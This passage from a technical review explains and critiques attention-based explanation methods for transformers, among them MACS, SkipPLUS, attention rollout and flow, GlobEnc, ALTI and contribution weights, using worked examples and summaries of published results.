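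Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens within the passage. To measure faithfulness, they hid either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring tokens and calculated how much the model's new output overlapped with its original output. The faithfulness score was the difference in overlap between the two cases.

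| Method | Ranking of answer tokens | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MACS | .601 | .315 |
| AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network | .565 | .323 |
| AtMan, which suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect | .315 | .055 |
| Attention rollout | .147 | .082 |
| Random scores | .113 | −.006 |

MACS was about as faithful as AttnLRP and required less computation. In a separate test on summarising news articles, it increased peak memory use by 11 per cent and reduced generation speed by 23 per cent, compared with 33 and 53 per cent for AttnLRP.

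A user should expect worse rankings than those reported. Each method produces new scores at every generation step, and Lan and colleagues used the step at which the method ranked the answer best. A user couldn't identify that step without already knowing where the answer is, which is what they would want the explanation to show. For MACS, the best step came before the model started to write the answer in 97.68 per cent of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores reflect the model's search for the answer and not just how closely the passage resembles the words being written.

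It is also unclear whether the multiplication contributes much. Removing the lower limit reduced the ranking score from .601 to .546, but lowering α to .2 only reduced it to .599. With α = .2, each factor is .8 + .2m, whose logarithm is almost a straight line for m between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors therefore ranks tokens almost exactly as adding the layers' maxima would. A rule close to an ordinary sum thus performed about as well as the default, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that MACS works because of consistency across layers. Changing how MACS combines heads had a clearer effect. Replacing the maximum with the mean reduced the score to .570, and replacing it with the minimum reduced it to .443.

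Lan and colleagues did not use the last-layer mean or the all-layer mean as baselines, so their results do not show that MACS improves on either. MACS is defensible as a quick way to find the relevant part of a passage while a model is generating text, preferably with the lower limit in place.

### Middle layers and skipping the early ones

A method can also leave out some layers, usually the early ones. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) does this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Mehri and colleagues observe that multiplying small numbers across layers can push nearly all the scores to zero, so they add the numbers instead. MACS addresses the same problem with its lower limit.

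Their first method, PLUS, takes an existing explanation method and applies it repeatedly to shorter versions of the model. It begins with the whole model, then treats the vectors entering the second layer as the input and explains only the layers from there to the end, and so on. The final scores are the sum of all these explanations. SkipPLUS does the same but starts halfway through the model:

s = Σ_ℓ E(f_ℓ, x_ℓ), for ℓ from ⌈L/2⌉ to L − 1

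Here E is the explanation method, x_ℓ is the set of vectors entering layer ℓ, and f_ℓ is the part of the model from layer ℓ to the output. The layers are numbered from 0, so a 12-layer model uses its last six. The simplest attention-based version, in which each layer supplies only its own attention row, averages the later half of the layers instead of all of them. In the two-layer example, only the second layer would remain, so the result would be the last-layer mean.

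The researchers chose the midpoint after dropping the early layers one at a time and finding two good starting points, the first layer and the middle one. They tested the methods on three vision transformers, two that recognise everyday objects and one that detects abnormalities in bone X-rays. In these tests, they removed the highest-scoring patches, added them to an empty image, or compared the scores with the object's true outline. The best method overall combined SkipPLUS with DecompX, which tracks how much each token contributes to the vectors in later layers. It outperformed all the others except when patches were added to an empty image for one of the three models, where it was still competitive. Adding up layers also improved the attention-based methods in the comparison.

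These results count against giving all layers equal weight, at least for images. Mehri and colleagues found that starting DecompX from the early layers produced noisy maps, and they wanted earlier layers to have less influence than later ones. They did not test text models, which they suggest as future work. Starting at the midpoint may not suit text, since that choice came from trials on vision models and positions most resemble words in a text model's early layers.

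Studies of what attention heads do in text generators also suggest that the last layer alone is too narrow a choice, although these studies did not test explanations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates the importance of each head in TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, on 500 school mathematics problems. The most important heads are mainly in layers 8 to 16, while many heads in the early and late layers have little importance. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses attention features to predict whether answers from Qwen3 and Llama models are correct. The most useful layers are around the middle, at average depths of 33 to 57 per cent. Starting from the last layer and adding earlier ones in blocks of five improved the predictions at first, but the improvement levelled off well before all the layers were included.

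A head that helps a model solve a mathematics problem does not necessarily attend to the words that explain the answer, so these results justify testing the middle layers but not trusting them. Fernandes and colleagues tested each layer separately against human labels. On film reviews, the best layer had an AUC of .75, compared with .68 for the mean of all layers. In translation, the best layer scored .65 for both the original and the translated words, compared with .62 and .59 for the mean.

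The best of 12 layers, like the best single head, may score well partly by luck, so choosing it is justified only if it also does well on texts that weren't used to choose it.

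## Following attention through the layers: rollout and flow

The last-layer mean and the all-layer mean don't account for how earlier layers mix information from different words into the vectors that later layers use. *Attention rollout* and *attention flow* are meant to correct for this by tracing the attention weights back through the layers to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed both methods in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Neither method needs labels, gradients or training.

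### Attention rollout

In the "not good" example, [CLS] attends to the position of "good" with a weight of .5 in layer 2, and that position attends to "not" with a weight of .6 in layer 1. Multiplying the two weights gives .3, the share that reaches [CLS] from "not" by way of "good". Rollout does this for every route through the layers and adds up the results.

Before multiplying, it adjusts each matrix for the residual connection. Let V be the matrix of token vectors entering a layer, with one row per token, and let A be the mean of the layer's attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema approximate the layer's output as

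V + AV = (A + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so they halve it to get the mixed matrix

M = 0.5A + 0.5I

Every token therefore keeps half of its own vector in every layer of every model. The split is equal because the approximation leaves out the value projection and the matrix after it, which can make the attention step's output much larger or smaller than V. It also leaves out the feed-forward network.

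For the example, the mixed matrices are as follows, with the weights on [CLS], "not" and "good" in that order.

| Row | Layer 1, mixed | Layer 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | .60 .20 .20 | .70 .05 .25 |
| "not" | .05 .70 .25 | .10 .70 .20 |
| "good" | .05 .30 .65 | .20 .10 .70 |

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer to the first:

R = M(L) · M(L−1) · … · M(1)

The explanation is the query row of R. Each entry in that row corresponds to one input token. To compute it, multiply the weights along each path from the query position at the top of the model to that token at the bottom, then add the products. With two layers and three tokens, there are three paths to each token, one through each position in the middle.

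| Input token | Through [CLS] | Through "not" | Through "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | .70 × .60 = .420 | .05 × .05 = .0025 | .25 × .05 = .0125 | .435 |
| "not" | .70 × .20 = .140 | .05 × .70 = .035 | .25 × .30 = .075 | .250 |
| "good" | .70 × .20 = .140 | .05 × .25 = .0125 | .25 × .65 = .1625 | .315 |

A 12-layer model with 50 tokens has 50¹¹ paths, about five billion billion, from a given output position to each input token, but matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Each row of each mixed matrix sums to 1, so each row of their product does too, and its scores form a saliency distribution over the input tokens.

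Rollout gives "good" .558 of the two words' combined score, compared with .833 for the last-layer mean and .643 for the all-layer mean. Rollout also responds to changes that do not affect the all-layer mean. If the layer 1 row of "good" gave no weight to "not", the rollout score of "not" would fall from .25 to .175.

Without the identity matrix, the product of the two attention matrices has a [CLS] row of (.14, .50, .36), and "not" becomes the top word. Multiplying out the standard version explains the difference:

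R = ¼ (I + A(1) + A(2) + A(2)A(1))

Only the last term follows attention through both layers, and it has a quarter of the weight. The two single-layer terms give "good" at least as much weight as "not", which is enough to keep "good" ahead. If attention's share in every layer were a instead of .5, "not" would score .5a and "good" would score .9a − .54a². "Not" therefore comes first only if a is above about .74, which means the residual connection's share is below about .26.

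In the invented deletion test, removing "not" changed the prediction far more than removing "good", which agrees with the version without the identity matrix. The calculation should still include the residual connection, since the model has one, but this result is a reason to measure the connection's share, as some later methods do, instead of fixing it at one half.

The order of multiplication matters too. Chen and colleagues print the rollout formula with the first layer on the left, the reverse of Abnar and Zuidema's order. If each row holds the weights that update one token, the reversed product gives (.48, .19, .33) for the example. Without the identity matrix, it gives (.32, .26, .42), which ranks "good" highest again. The printed formula may not match their code, but anyone who copies it should check whether the weights that update each token are stored in a row or a column.

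Rollout can also explain a single head. Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix by the ordinary rollout of the layers below, because those layers have already combined their heads. With the same mixing, head a of layer 2 gives (.52, .24, .25) and head b gives (.35, .27, .38). Their average is the standard rollout. Part of head a's .7 on [CLS] now goes to the two words through layer 1.

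### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that a connection can carry. A token's score is the largest amount that can pass from the query position to that token within these capacities, with every position in between passing on exactly what it receives. Computing this score is the *maximum flow* problem from graph theory.

A single path can carry no more than its smallest weight. In the two-layer example, the three paths to a token have no connections in common, so the maximum flow is the sum of their smallest weights:

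- [CLS]: .60 + .05 + .05 = .70
- "not": .20 + .05 + .25 = .50
- "good": .20 + .05 + .25 = .50

The two words get equal scores. The scores add up to 1.7 because the method calculates the flow to each token separately, with the full capacity of the network available each time. Rescaling them gives a saliency distribution of about (.41, .29, .29). In deeper models the paths overlap, so adding the smallest weight on each path would count some capacity twice, and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm instead.

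Ties are likely because the flow each token can receive is limited. No token can receive more than 1, the total leaving the query position, or more than its column total in the mixed matrix of layer 1. Those totals are .70, 1.20 and 1.10 in the example, so [CLS] has already reached its limit. In a deep model with many paths, several tokens can reach a limit of 1 together. This is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's examples, where flow spread the scores over a set of important tokens and rollout concentrated them on fewer.

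Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For a model with L layers and a text of n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema state that the time grows with L × n² for rollout and L² × n⁴ for flow. The rollout figure is too low if it refers to the whole matrix R, since multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or about L × n³ for all the layers. It is correct for a single query row, because one can start with that row of the last layer's matrix and multiply it by the earlier layers' matrices one at a time, which takes n² multiplications per layer.

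The figure for flow is also for a single query row. The network has about L × n positions and L × n² connections, and good algorithms take time proportional to their product, L² × n³, for each input token. For BERT-base and a text of 500 tokens, these formulas give 3 million steps for one row of rollout, 1.5 billion for the full matrix and 9 trillion for one row of flow. The formulas describe how the number of steps grows and do not predict running times, but they show why flow is impractical for long texts.

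### How well the scores match the effect of removing words

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a task in which it is clear which word should matter. They trained a small transformer to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key", not "cabinets". It had 6 layers with 8 heads each, no causal mask and a [CLS] token for the classifier, and its predictions were right 96 per cent of the time.

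To measure a word's importance, they replaced it with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores of [CLS]. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives averages over 2,000 test sentences. Raw attention uses only the layer named at the top of the column, while rollout and flow trace attention from that layer down to the input.

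| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | .69 | .10 | −.11 | −.09 | .20 | .29 |
| Rollout | .32 | .38 | .51 | .62 | .70 | .71 |
| Flow | .32 | .44 | .70 | .70 | .71 | .70 |

At the last layer, which produces the prediction, rollout and flow correlate with word importance much more strongly than raw attention does. Measuring importance with gradients instead of by blanking out words gives last-layer correlations of .46 for raw attention, .54 for rollout and .61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout.

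However, raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout through all six. Its correlation with blanked words is .69, compared with .71 for rollout, and its correlation with gradients is .53, compared with .54. The results vary widely between sentences, and both blanked-word correlations have standard deviations of about .25. Only flow clearly outperforms first-layer attention, and it does so only on the gradient measure. For this model, then, a single row of attention from the first layer, where the vectors still represent individual words, provides most of the gain over the last-layer mean. The comparison did not include the all-layer mean, which contains that row.

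In layer 1, the rollout weights are the raw attention weights halved, plus .5 for [CLS]. Halving every weight preserves their order, so only [CLS] can move relative to the other tokens. Yet the correlation in the first column of the table falls from .69 for raw attention to .32 for rollout, presumably because [CLS] moves to the top of the ranking. The share that [CLS] keeps through the residual term shrinks with depth, from .5 after one layer to .016 after six. Some of rollout's improvement between layers 1 and 6 may come from [CLS] moving back down the ranking rather than from better tracing of the words. Leaving [CLS] out of the ranking would separate the two effects.

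The advantage almost disappeared on a second model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for 100 sentences in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At the last layer, all three methods correlated only weakly with the gradients, with average correlations of .09 for raw attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for flow. The standard deviations were about .2, so each average is uncertain by roughly .02 and the differences could be due to chance.

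They also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow were both consistent with the pronoun BERT preferred. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow was. These examples show that the methods can give different answers about which person a pronoun refers to, but two sentences are too few to establish which method is better.

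In a newer study, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four models to sort images of semiconductor wafers into eight defect classes and one class for wafers without a defect. They explained one model, a 12-layer vision transformer, with rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients. They then set the highest-scoring pixels to zero step by step and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A lower area means that the explanation found influential pixels sooner. The area was .211 for the transformer with rollout and between .432 and .525 for the other models with Grad-CAM.

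This is a good result for rollout, but it depends on the test. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and observes the output, had an area of about 0.1 on all four models. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the models reversed. The main comparison also pairs each explanation method with different models, so it doesn't isolate how much of the result comes from multiplying the layers.

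### Losing detail with depth

Multiplying many mixed matrices tends to make the rows of the product more alike. If the rows were all identical, every token would have the same explanation, whether it was [CLS], "not" or "good".

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the *Dobrushin coefficient*, a standard tool for studying matrices whose rows sum to 1. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a matrix P:

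κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |P[i, j] − P[k, j]|

The coefficient is 0 if all the rows are identical, and 1 if there are two rows that put no weight on the same token. In layer 1 of the example, the mixed rows of [CLS] and "not" differ by .55, .50 and .05. Half the sum is .55, and no other pair differs by more, so κ = .55. In layer 2 the same two rows differ by .60, .65 and .05, which gives κ = .65. The full rollout matrix is:

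| Row | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | .435 | .250 | .315 |
| "not" | .105 | .570 | .325 |
| "good" | .160 | .320 | .520 |

Here the rows for [CLS] and "not" again differ the most, and κ = .33. The rows are already more alike than in either layer alone.

Biccari and colleagues use the coefficient to show how close rollout is to a matrix with only one distinct row, which mathematicians call a *rank-one* matrix. Let v be the mean of all the rows of R, and let E be the largest total difference between any row and v. For n tokens,

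κ(R) ≤ E ≤ 2 · (n − 1)/n · κ(R)

In the example, v is (.233, .380, .387). E must lie between .33 and .44, and it is .40, from the [CLS] row. When κ is close to zero, so is E, and every row is nearly equal to v. The choice of query row then no longer matters, because any row gives approximately the column totals divided by n.

A small coefficient κ does not indicate how evenly the weight in v is distributed. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is 0 both for a matrix in which every row is uniform and for one in which every row puts all its weight on the same token. Their analysis is therefore consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's observation that rollout patterns became more distinct in higher layers, because rows can become more alike even as each becomes more uneven.

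The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. In the example, this bound is .55 × .65 = .36, slightly above the actual .33. The bound alone does not guarantee that κ approaches zero as layers are added, even though every layer's coefficient is below 1 when all the attention weights are positive. The coefficient of a mixed matrix is at most (1 + κ(A))/2, and if κ(A) were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on in successive layers, the bound would level off near .58 however deep the model was. A guarantee requires an extra condition, such as a fixed limit below 1 that κ(A) never exceeds in any layer.

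To measure what happens in practice, Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood measurements and other variables, using each variable as one token. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test data and calculated the coefficient for each depth.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient |
|---|---|
| 3 | .17 |
| 5 | .047 |
| 7 | .012 |
| 11 | .00076 |
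| 20 | .0000015 |

By 11 layers, all 72 variables had practically the same row. Rollout lost detail as the models got deeper, but the models still explained 69 to 70 per cent of the variation in age at every depth tested.

The coefficient roughly halved with each additional layer. The part of a token's score that comes purely from the identity matrix, .5 to the power L, also halves with each layer. This suggests that the small differences left between the rows came mostly from the fixed residual share rather than the attention weights. Without the identity matrix, detail would be lost faster, and the coefficient of the two-layer example would be .04 instead of .33.

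These figures come from models of tables, not text, and the variables had no order. Language models whose tokens attend to very different positions could lose detail more slowly, so it helps to calculate κ for the specific model. If κ is close to zero, a rollout explanation of a particular token is not worth showing.

The column totals may still carry some information. Biccari and colleagues compared the six variables with the highest totals to the top six from a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The average overlap was 50 to 78 per cent, depending on the depth, while two random selections would overlap by about 8 per cent. Across all 72 variables, however, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and do not claim that it is a faithful explanation.

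### The first token under a causal mask

Rollout has a more specific problem in models that generate text. The mask hides later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention row is (1, 0, …, 0) in every layer, and mixing it with the identity matrix leaves it unchanged.

One can picture rollout as a random walk that starts from the query position in the last layer. At each layer, the walk moves to a position with probability equal to that position's mixed weight, and a token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. Under a causal mask, the walk can only stay put or move to an earlier token, so it can never leave the first token, which is called an *absorbing state*.

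If every later token gives the first token a weight of at least ε in every layer, the probability that the walk has not reached the first token after L layers is at most (1 − ε/2)^L. The ε is halved because the residual connection takes a fixed half of the weight in each layer. With ε = .2 and 32 layers, this probability is at most about .03, so the first token receives at least 96 per cent of the total score regardless of its content. This happens even if the weights do not favour the first token, though in many heads they do.

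The drift occurs even without any such preference in the three-token text used earlier, where each token attends evenly to all the tokens it can see. The table gives the scores of the first, middle and last tokens when the last token is the query.

| Layers | No residual term | Attention share .5 (standard rollout) | Attention share .1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 .33 .33 | .17 .17 .67 | .03 .03 .93 |
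| 2 | .61 .28 .11 | .32 .24 .44 | .07 .06 .87 |
| 6 | .97 .03 .00 | .73 .18 .09 | .19 .15 .66 |
| 12 | 1.00 .00 .00 | .94 .05 .01 | .36 .21 .44 |

After 12 layers, standard rollout assigns a weight of 0.94 to the first token, although no layer singles it out. The rows of the rollout matrix are also nearly identical by then, so this is an extreme case of the loss of detail that the Dobrushin coefficient measures.

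Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result for products of attention matrices without a residual term. They assume that the model's query, key and value matrices are limited in size, which keeps every visible token's weight above some positive ε. In each layer, the j − 1 tokens before token j receive at least (j − 1)ε of the weight, and none of it can return to token j or later tokens. After t further layers, the score of token j is therefore at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C is a constant below 1. This bound falls to zero as t grows for every token except the first.

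Changing the mask does not remove the problem. Wu and colleagues show that if each token can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight still ends up on the first token, but more slowly. If every token can see the first K tokens, including those K tokens themselves, the weight collects on that prefix as a whole. Some models also lower attention scores in proportion to distance, which favours recent tokens within each layer. With t layers and a penalty of strength m, the combined weight then peaks roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, so adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text.

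Some of the drift comes from the model itself, not only from the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list, with the correct item equally likely to be anywhere. Deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. In full-sized language models, however, which have residual connections, influence does not collapse onto the first token.

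*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to include residual connections. The result depends on the sum of attention's shares over all the layers. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, later tokens keep some of the weight, but if it grows without limit, all the weight moves to the first token. Any fixed positive share makes the sum grow without limit, so the residual term in standard rollout only delays the collapse.

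They then compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. To measure influence, they used gradients to calculate how sensitive the probability of the predicted next token was to each input position, and averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the rollout scores would have to move to match the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the mean error was .62 without a residual term, .60 with the fixed share of .5, and .09 with shares measured separately for each layer.

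The fixed share thus brought almost no improvement over ignoring the residual connection. An error of .60 would be expected if rollout put nearly all the importance on the first token while the measured influence was centred about 60 per cent of the way through the text. The comparison uses profiles averaged over many texts. For some models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the attention weights, and for others they included the effect of the value vectors. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that standard rollout misjudges the importance of positions in these models, but it does not test how well the corrected version ranks the words of a single text.

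*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains the shape of the measured influence with a simpler model, in which every token attends evenly to all visible tokens, as in the table above. Early tokens gain influence because many paths lead to them, and the last token keeps a share through the residual connections alone. If attention's share is a in each of L layers, the last token's share through this route is (1 − a)^L. With 24 layers, it is .08 when a = .1, but only .00000006 when a = .5. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage, so the profile is U-shaped, like the bottom right cell of the table. Chowdhury found this profile in the gradients of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The trained model had the same broad shape, with added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

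Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens under a causal mask. They advised users to normalise for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but did not specify how. One option is to divide each score by the score the token would receive if all attention were spread evenly, which would make the three tokens in the table equal. This is hard to do when the first token has nearly all the weight, because the other scores are too small to compare reliably. Lan and colleagues likewise argue that rollout may not give clear results in deep models with long inputs. A correction can also remove too much of the early tokens' weight, since the gradients show that language models do rely more on the beginning of a text than on its middle.

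## Correcting attention with values, residuals and gradients before combining it

Averaging, rollout and flow use only the attention weights, so they leave out the value vectors and the later steps of each layer. Some methods therefore use the model's internal vectors or the gradients of its output to correct the attention matrices before combining them.

### What an attention weight leaves out

One can split the learned matrix that follows the heads, the output projection, into one block per head and write the attention step as a sum over heads and tokens:

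oᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ A(h)[i, j] · fₕ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and fₕ(xⱼ) is the result of applying head h's value projection and then its block of the output projection to xⱼ. The attention weight scales fₕ(xⱼ) but does not measure its length or direction.

Suppose a head updates [CLS] with an attention weight of .8 on a comma and .2 on "not". If the comma's transformed vector has length .5 and that of "not" has length 5, the weighted vectors have lengths .8 × .5 = .4 and .2 × 5 = 1. "Not" therefore contributes 2.5 times as much as the comma, although it has only a quarter of the attention weight.

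The residual connection, the feed-forward network and *layer normalisation* also affect the result. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

### Measuring the length of the vectors

The simplest correction replaces each attention weight with the length of the weighted, transformed vector. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, credit this norm-based method to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) and give the formula

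N[i, j] = ‖ Σₕ A(h)[i, j] · fₕ(xⱼ) ‖

The method adds the heads' vectors and then measures the length of the sum, so it needs no separate rule for combining heads. If two heads pass on opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors cancel out, whereas averaging the attention weights would count both heads.

Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the first layer normalisation in 2021. For the residual connection, they add xᵢ to the sum when i = j. To divide the layer normalisation among the tokens, they apply it to each token's part u separately, but with the standard deviation sᵢ of the whole vector:

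gᵢ(u) = γ ⊙ (u − mean(u)) / sᵢ

where γ holds the learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They found that in BERT a token's own part far outweighs what it takes in from others, so rollout's equal split understates the residual connection.

GlobEnc extends this to the end of the layer, where BERT has a feed-forward network, another residual connection and another layer normalisation. The feed-forward network is non-linear, so its output can't be split exactly into one part per token. Modarressi and colleagues omit that output and apply the second normalisation to the parts from the attention block. The feed-forward network then affects the scores only through the standard deviation that the second normalisation divides by. They measure the length of each resulting part and multiply the layers' matrices as in rollout, but without mixing in the identity matrix, because the lengths already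 include the residual connection.

They tested each step on BERT-base models trained for sentiment, logical inference between sentences, and hate speech. They used *gradient × input* as the reference, which multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average rank correlation between this reference and the [CLS] row of the product of all the layers' matrices.

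| What the matrices contain | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −.11 | −.06 | .12 |
| Attention, residual share of .5 (standard rollout) | −.24 | −.05 | .13 |
| Attention, measured residual share | .19 | .27 | .53 |
| Vector lengths only | .44 | .47 | .43 |
| Lengths with residual connection | .73 | .75 | .66 |
| Lengths with residual connection and first normalisation | −.21 | −.06 | .08 |
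| Lengths with residual connection and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | .77 | .78 | .72 |

Measuring the residual share instead of fixing it at one half improved the results on all three tasks, as it did in the later work on position bias in text generators. Adding only the first normalisation removed the entire gain. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have unusually large learned weights in the same dimensions but with opposite effects, and suspect that they partly cancel each other out. A more complete correction can therefore give worse results than a simpler one if it includes only the first of the layer's two normalisations.

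Multiplying the layers also helped once the matrices were corrected. On sentiment, GlobEnc's matrix for layer 12 alone had a correlation of .41 with gradient × input, compared with .77 for the product. However, gradient × input is only an explanation method, so a high correlation shows that the two methods agree, not necessarily that either is faithful.

### Taking direction into account

A vector's length doesn't show whether the vector adds to the layer's output or opposes it. In the calculation above, the weighted vectors for the comma and "not" have lengths of 0.4 and 1. The table shows the comma's share if its vector points in the same direction as the vector for "not", at right angles to it, or in the opposite direction. The example leaves out the residual connection and layer normalisation.

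| Direction of the comma's vector | Attention | Length | ALTI | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as "not" | .80 | .29 | .29 | .29 |
| At right angles | .80 | .29 | .29 | .14 |
| Opposite | .80 | .29 | 0 | −.67 |

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. It gives a token a high score if its part is close to the complete output. Let yᵢ be the output of the attention block after the residual connection and first normalisation, and T[i, j] the part that comes from token j. The score is

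C[i, j] = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − T[i, j]‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − T[i, k]‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. Ferrando and colleagues prefer this to ordinary length because a few dimensions in these models have extremely large values, which squaring would make even more dominant. A drawback is that the result depends on the axes. In the middle row of the table, both vectors lie along an axis, and rotating them together by 45 degrees would lower the comma's share from .29 to 0. Each row of C sums to 1, and ALTI multiplies the layers' matrices in the same order as rollout, again without adding the identity.

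Ferrando and colleagues tested the method by measuring comprehensiveness, the fall in probability after deleting the top-ranked tokens, averaged over deletions of up to half the text. Higher scores are better. The results below are for BERT on three sets of reviews and on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

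| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | .074 | .076 | .090 | .108 |
| GlobEnc | .174 | .118 | .207 | .251 |
| Gradient × input (length) | .199 | .081 | .197 | .279 |
| Integrated gradients (length) | .223 | .111 | .214 | .315 |
| ALTI | .317 | .255 | .308 | .372 |

ALTI was also best on RoBERTa and DistilBERT. A separate comparison in the paper gives ALTI a lower figure on Yelp, .221, which would still be the highest in its column. GlobEnc's tests used gradient × input as their reference, but it scored well below ALTI on all four datasets, which is a reason not to rely on agreement with it.

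Ferrando and colleagues attribute much of the gain to measuring distance instead of length. With everything else equal, this change raised the score on SST-2 from .134 to .300. But their length-based version included only the first layer normalisation, a combination that did badly in GlobEnc's tests. GlobEnc's score of .174 is a fairer baseline, and ALTI's advantage over it is still large. Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI.

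Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, object that a distance cannot separate a vector that opposes the output from one that is merely far away. In the table, ALTI gives the opposing comma a score of 0, the same as it would give a token that had no effect. Their own measure projects each token's weighted vector onto the output of the attention step:

c(h)[i, j] = ⟨oᵢ, A(h)[i, j] · fₕ(xⱼ)⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = A(h)[i, j] · (‖fₕ(xⱼ)‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, fₕ(xⱼ))

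The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The last expression multiplies the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by the cosine of its angle to the output. The contribution weights for position i sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1. In the example with the opposing comma, "not" has a weight of 1.67.

The correction is largest for *attention sinks*, tokens that receive much attention but carry little content. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first token receives .708 of the attention on average but has a contribution weight of .142. The paper reports identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are .632 and .243.

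For all other tokens in Llama 3.1-8B, attention alone accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying attention by relative length raises this to 58 per cent, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83 per cent, so direction matters more than length in this decomposition. These percentages show how closely the simpler measures approximate contribution weights. A separate test is needed to show whether contribution weights are a better explanation.

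Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran such a test on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). For every head, they scored each token by its average absolute contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the transformed value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text.

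On GSM8K, contribution weights ranked tokens better than raw attention and two length-based measures for every model and removal rate: removing their top tokens did the most damage, and removing their bottom tokens did the least. The order was largely the same on FineWeb-Edu, except when the researchers removed top tokens from DeepSeek-7B. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. On Llama 3.1-8B, contribution weights also let the researchers remove more low-scoring tokens before accuracy fell on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ.

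The main test protected attention sinks from removal. Without that protection, ranking tokens by attention made the models collapse immediately, because the sinks were removed first. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, and performance fell more gradually. The model still depends on its sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. They found that this vector tends to point away from other tokens' value vectors, and argue that it cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights.

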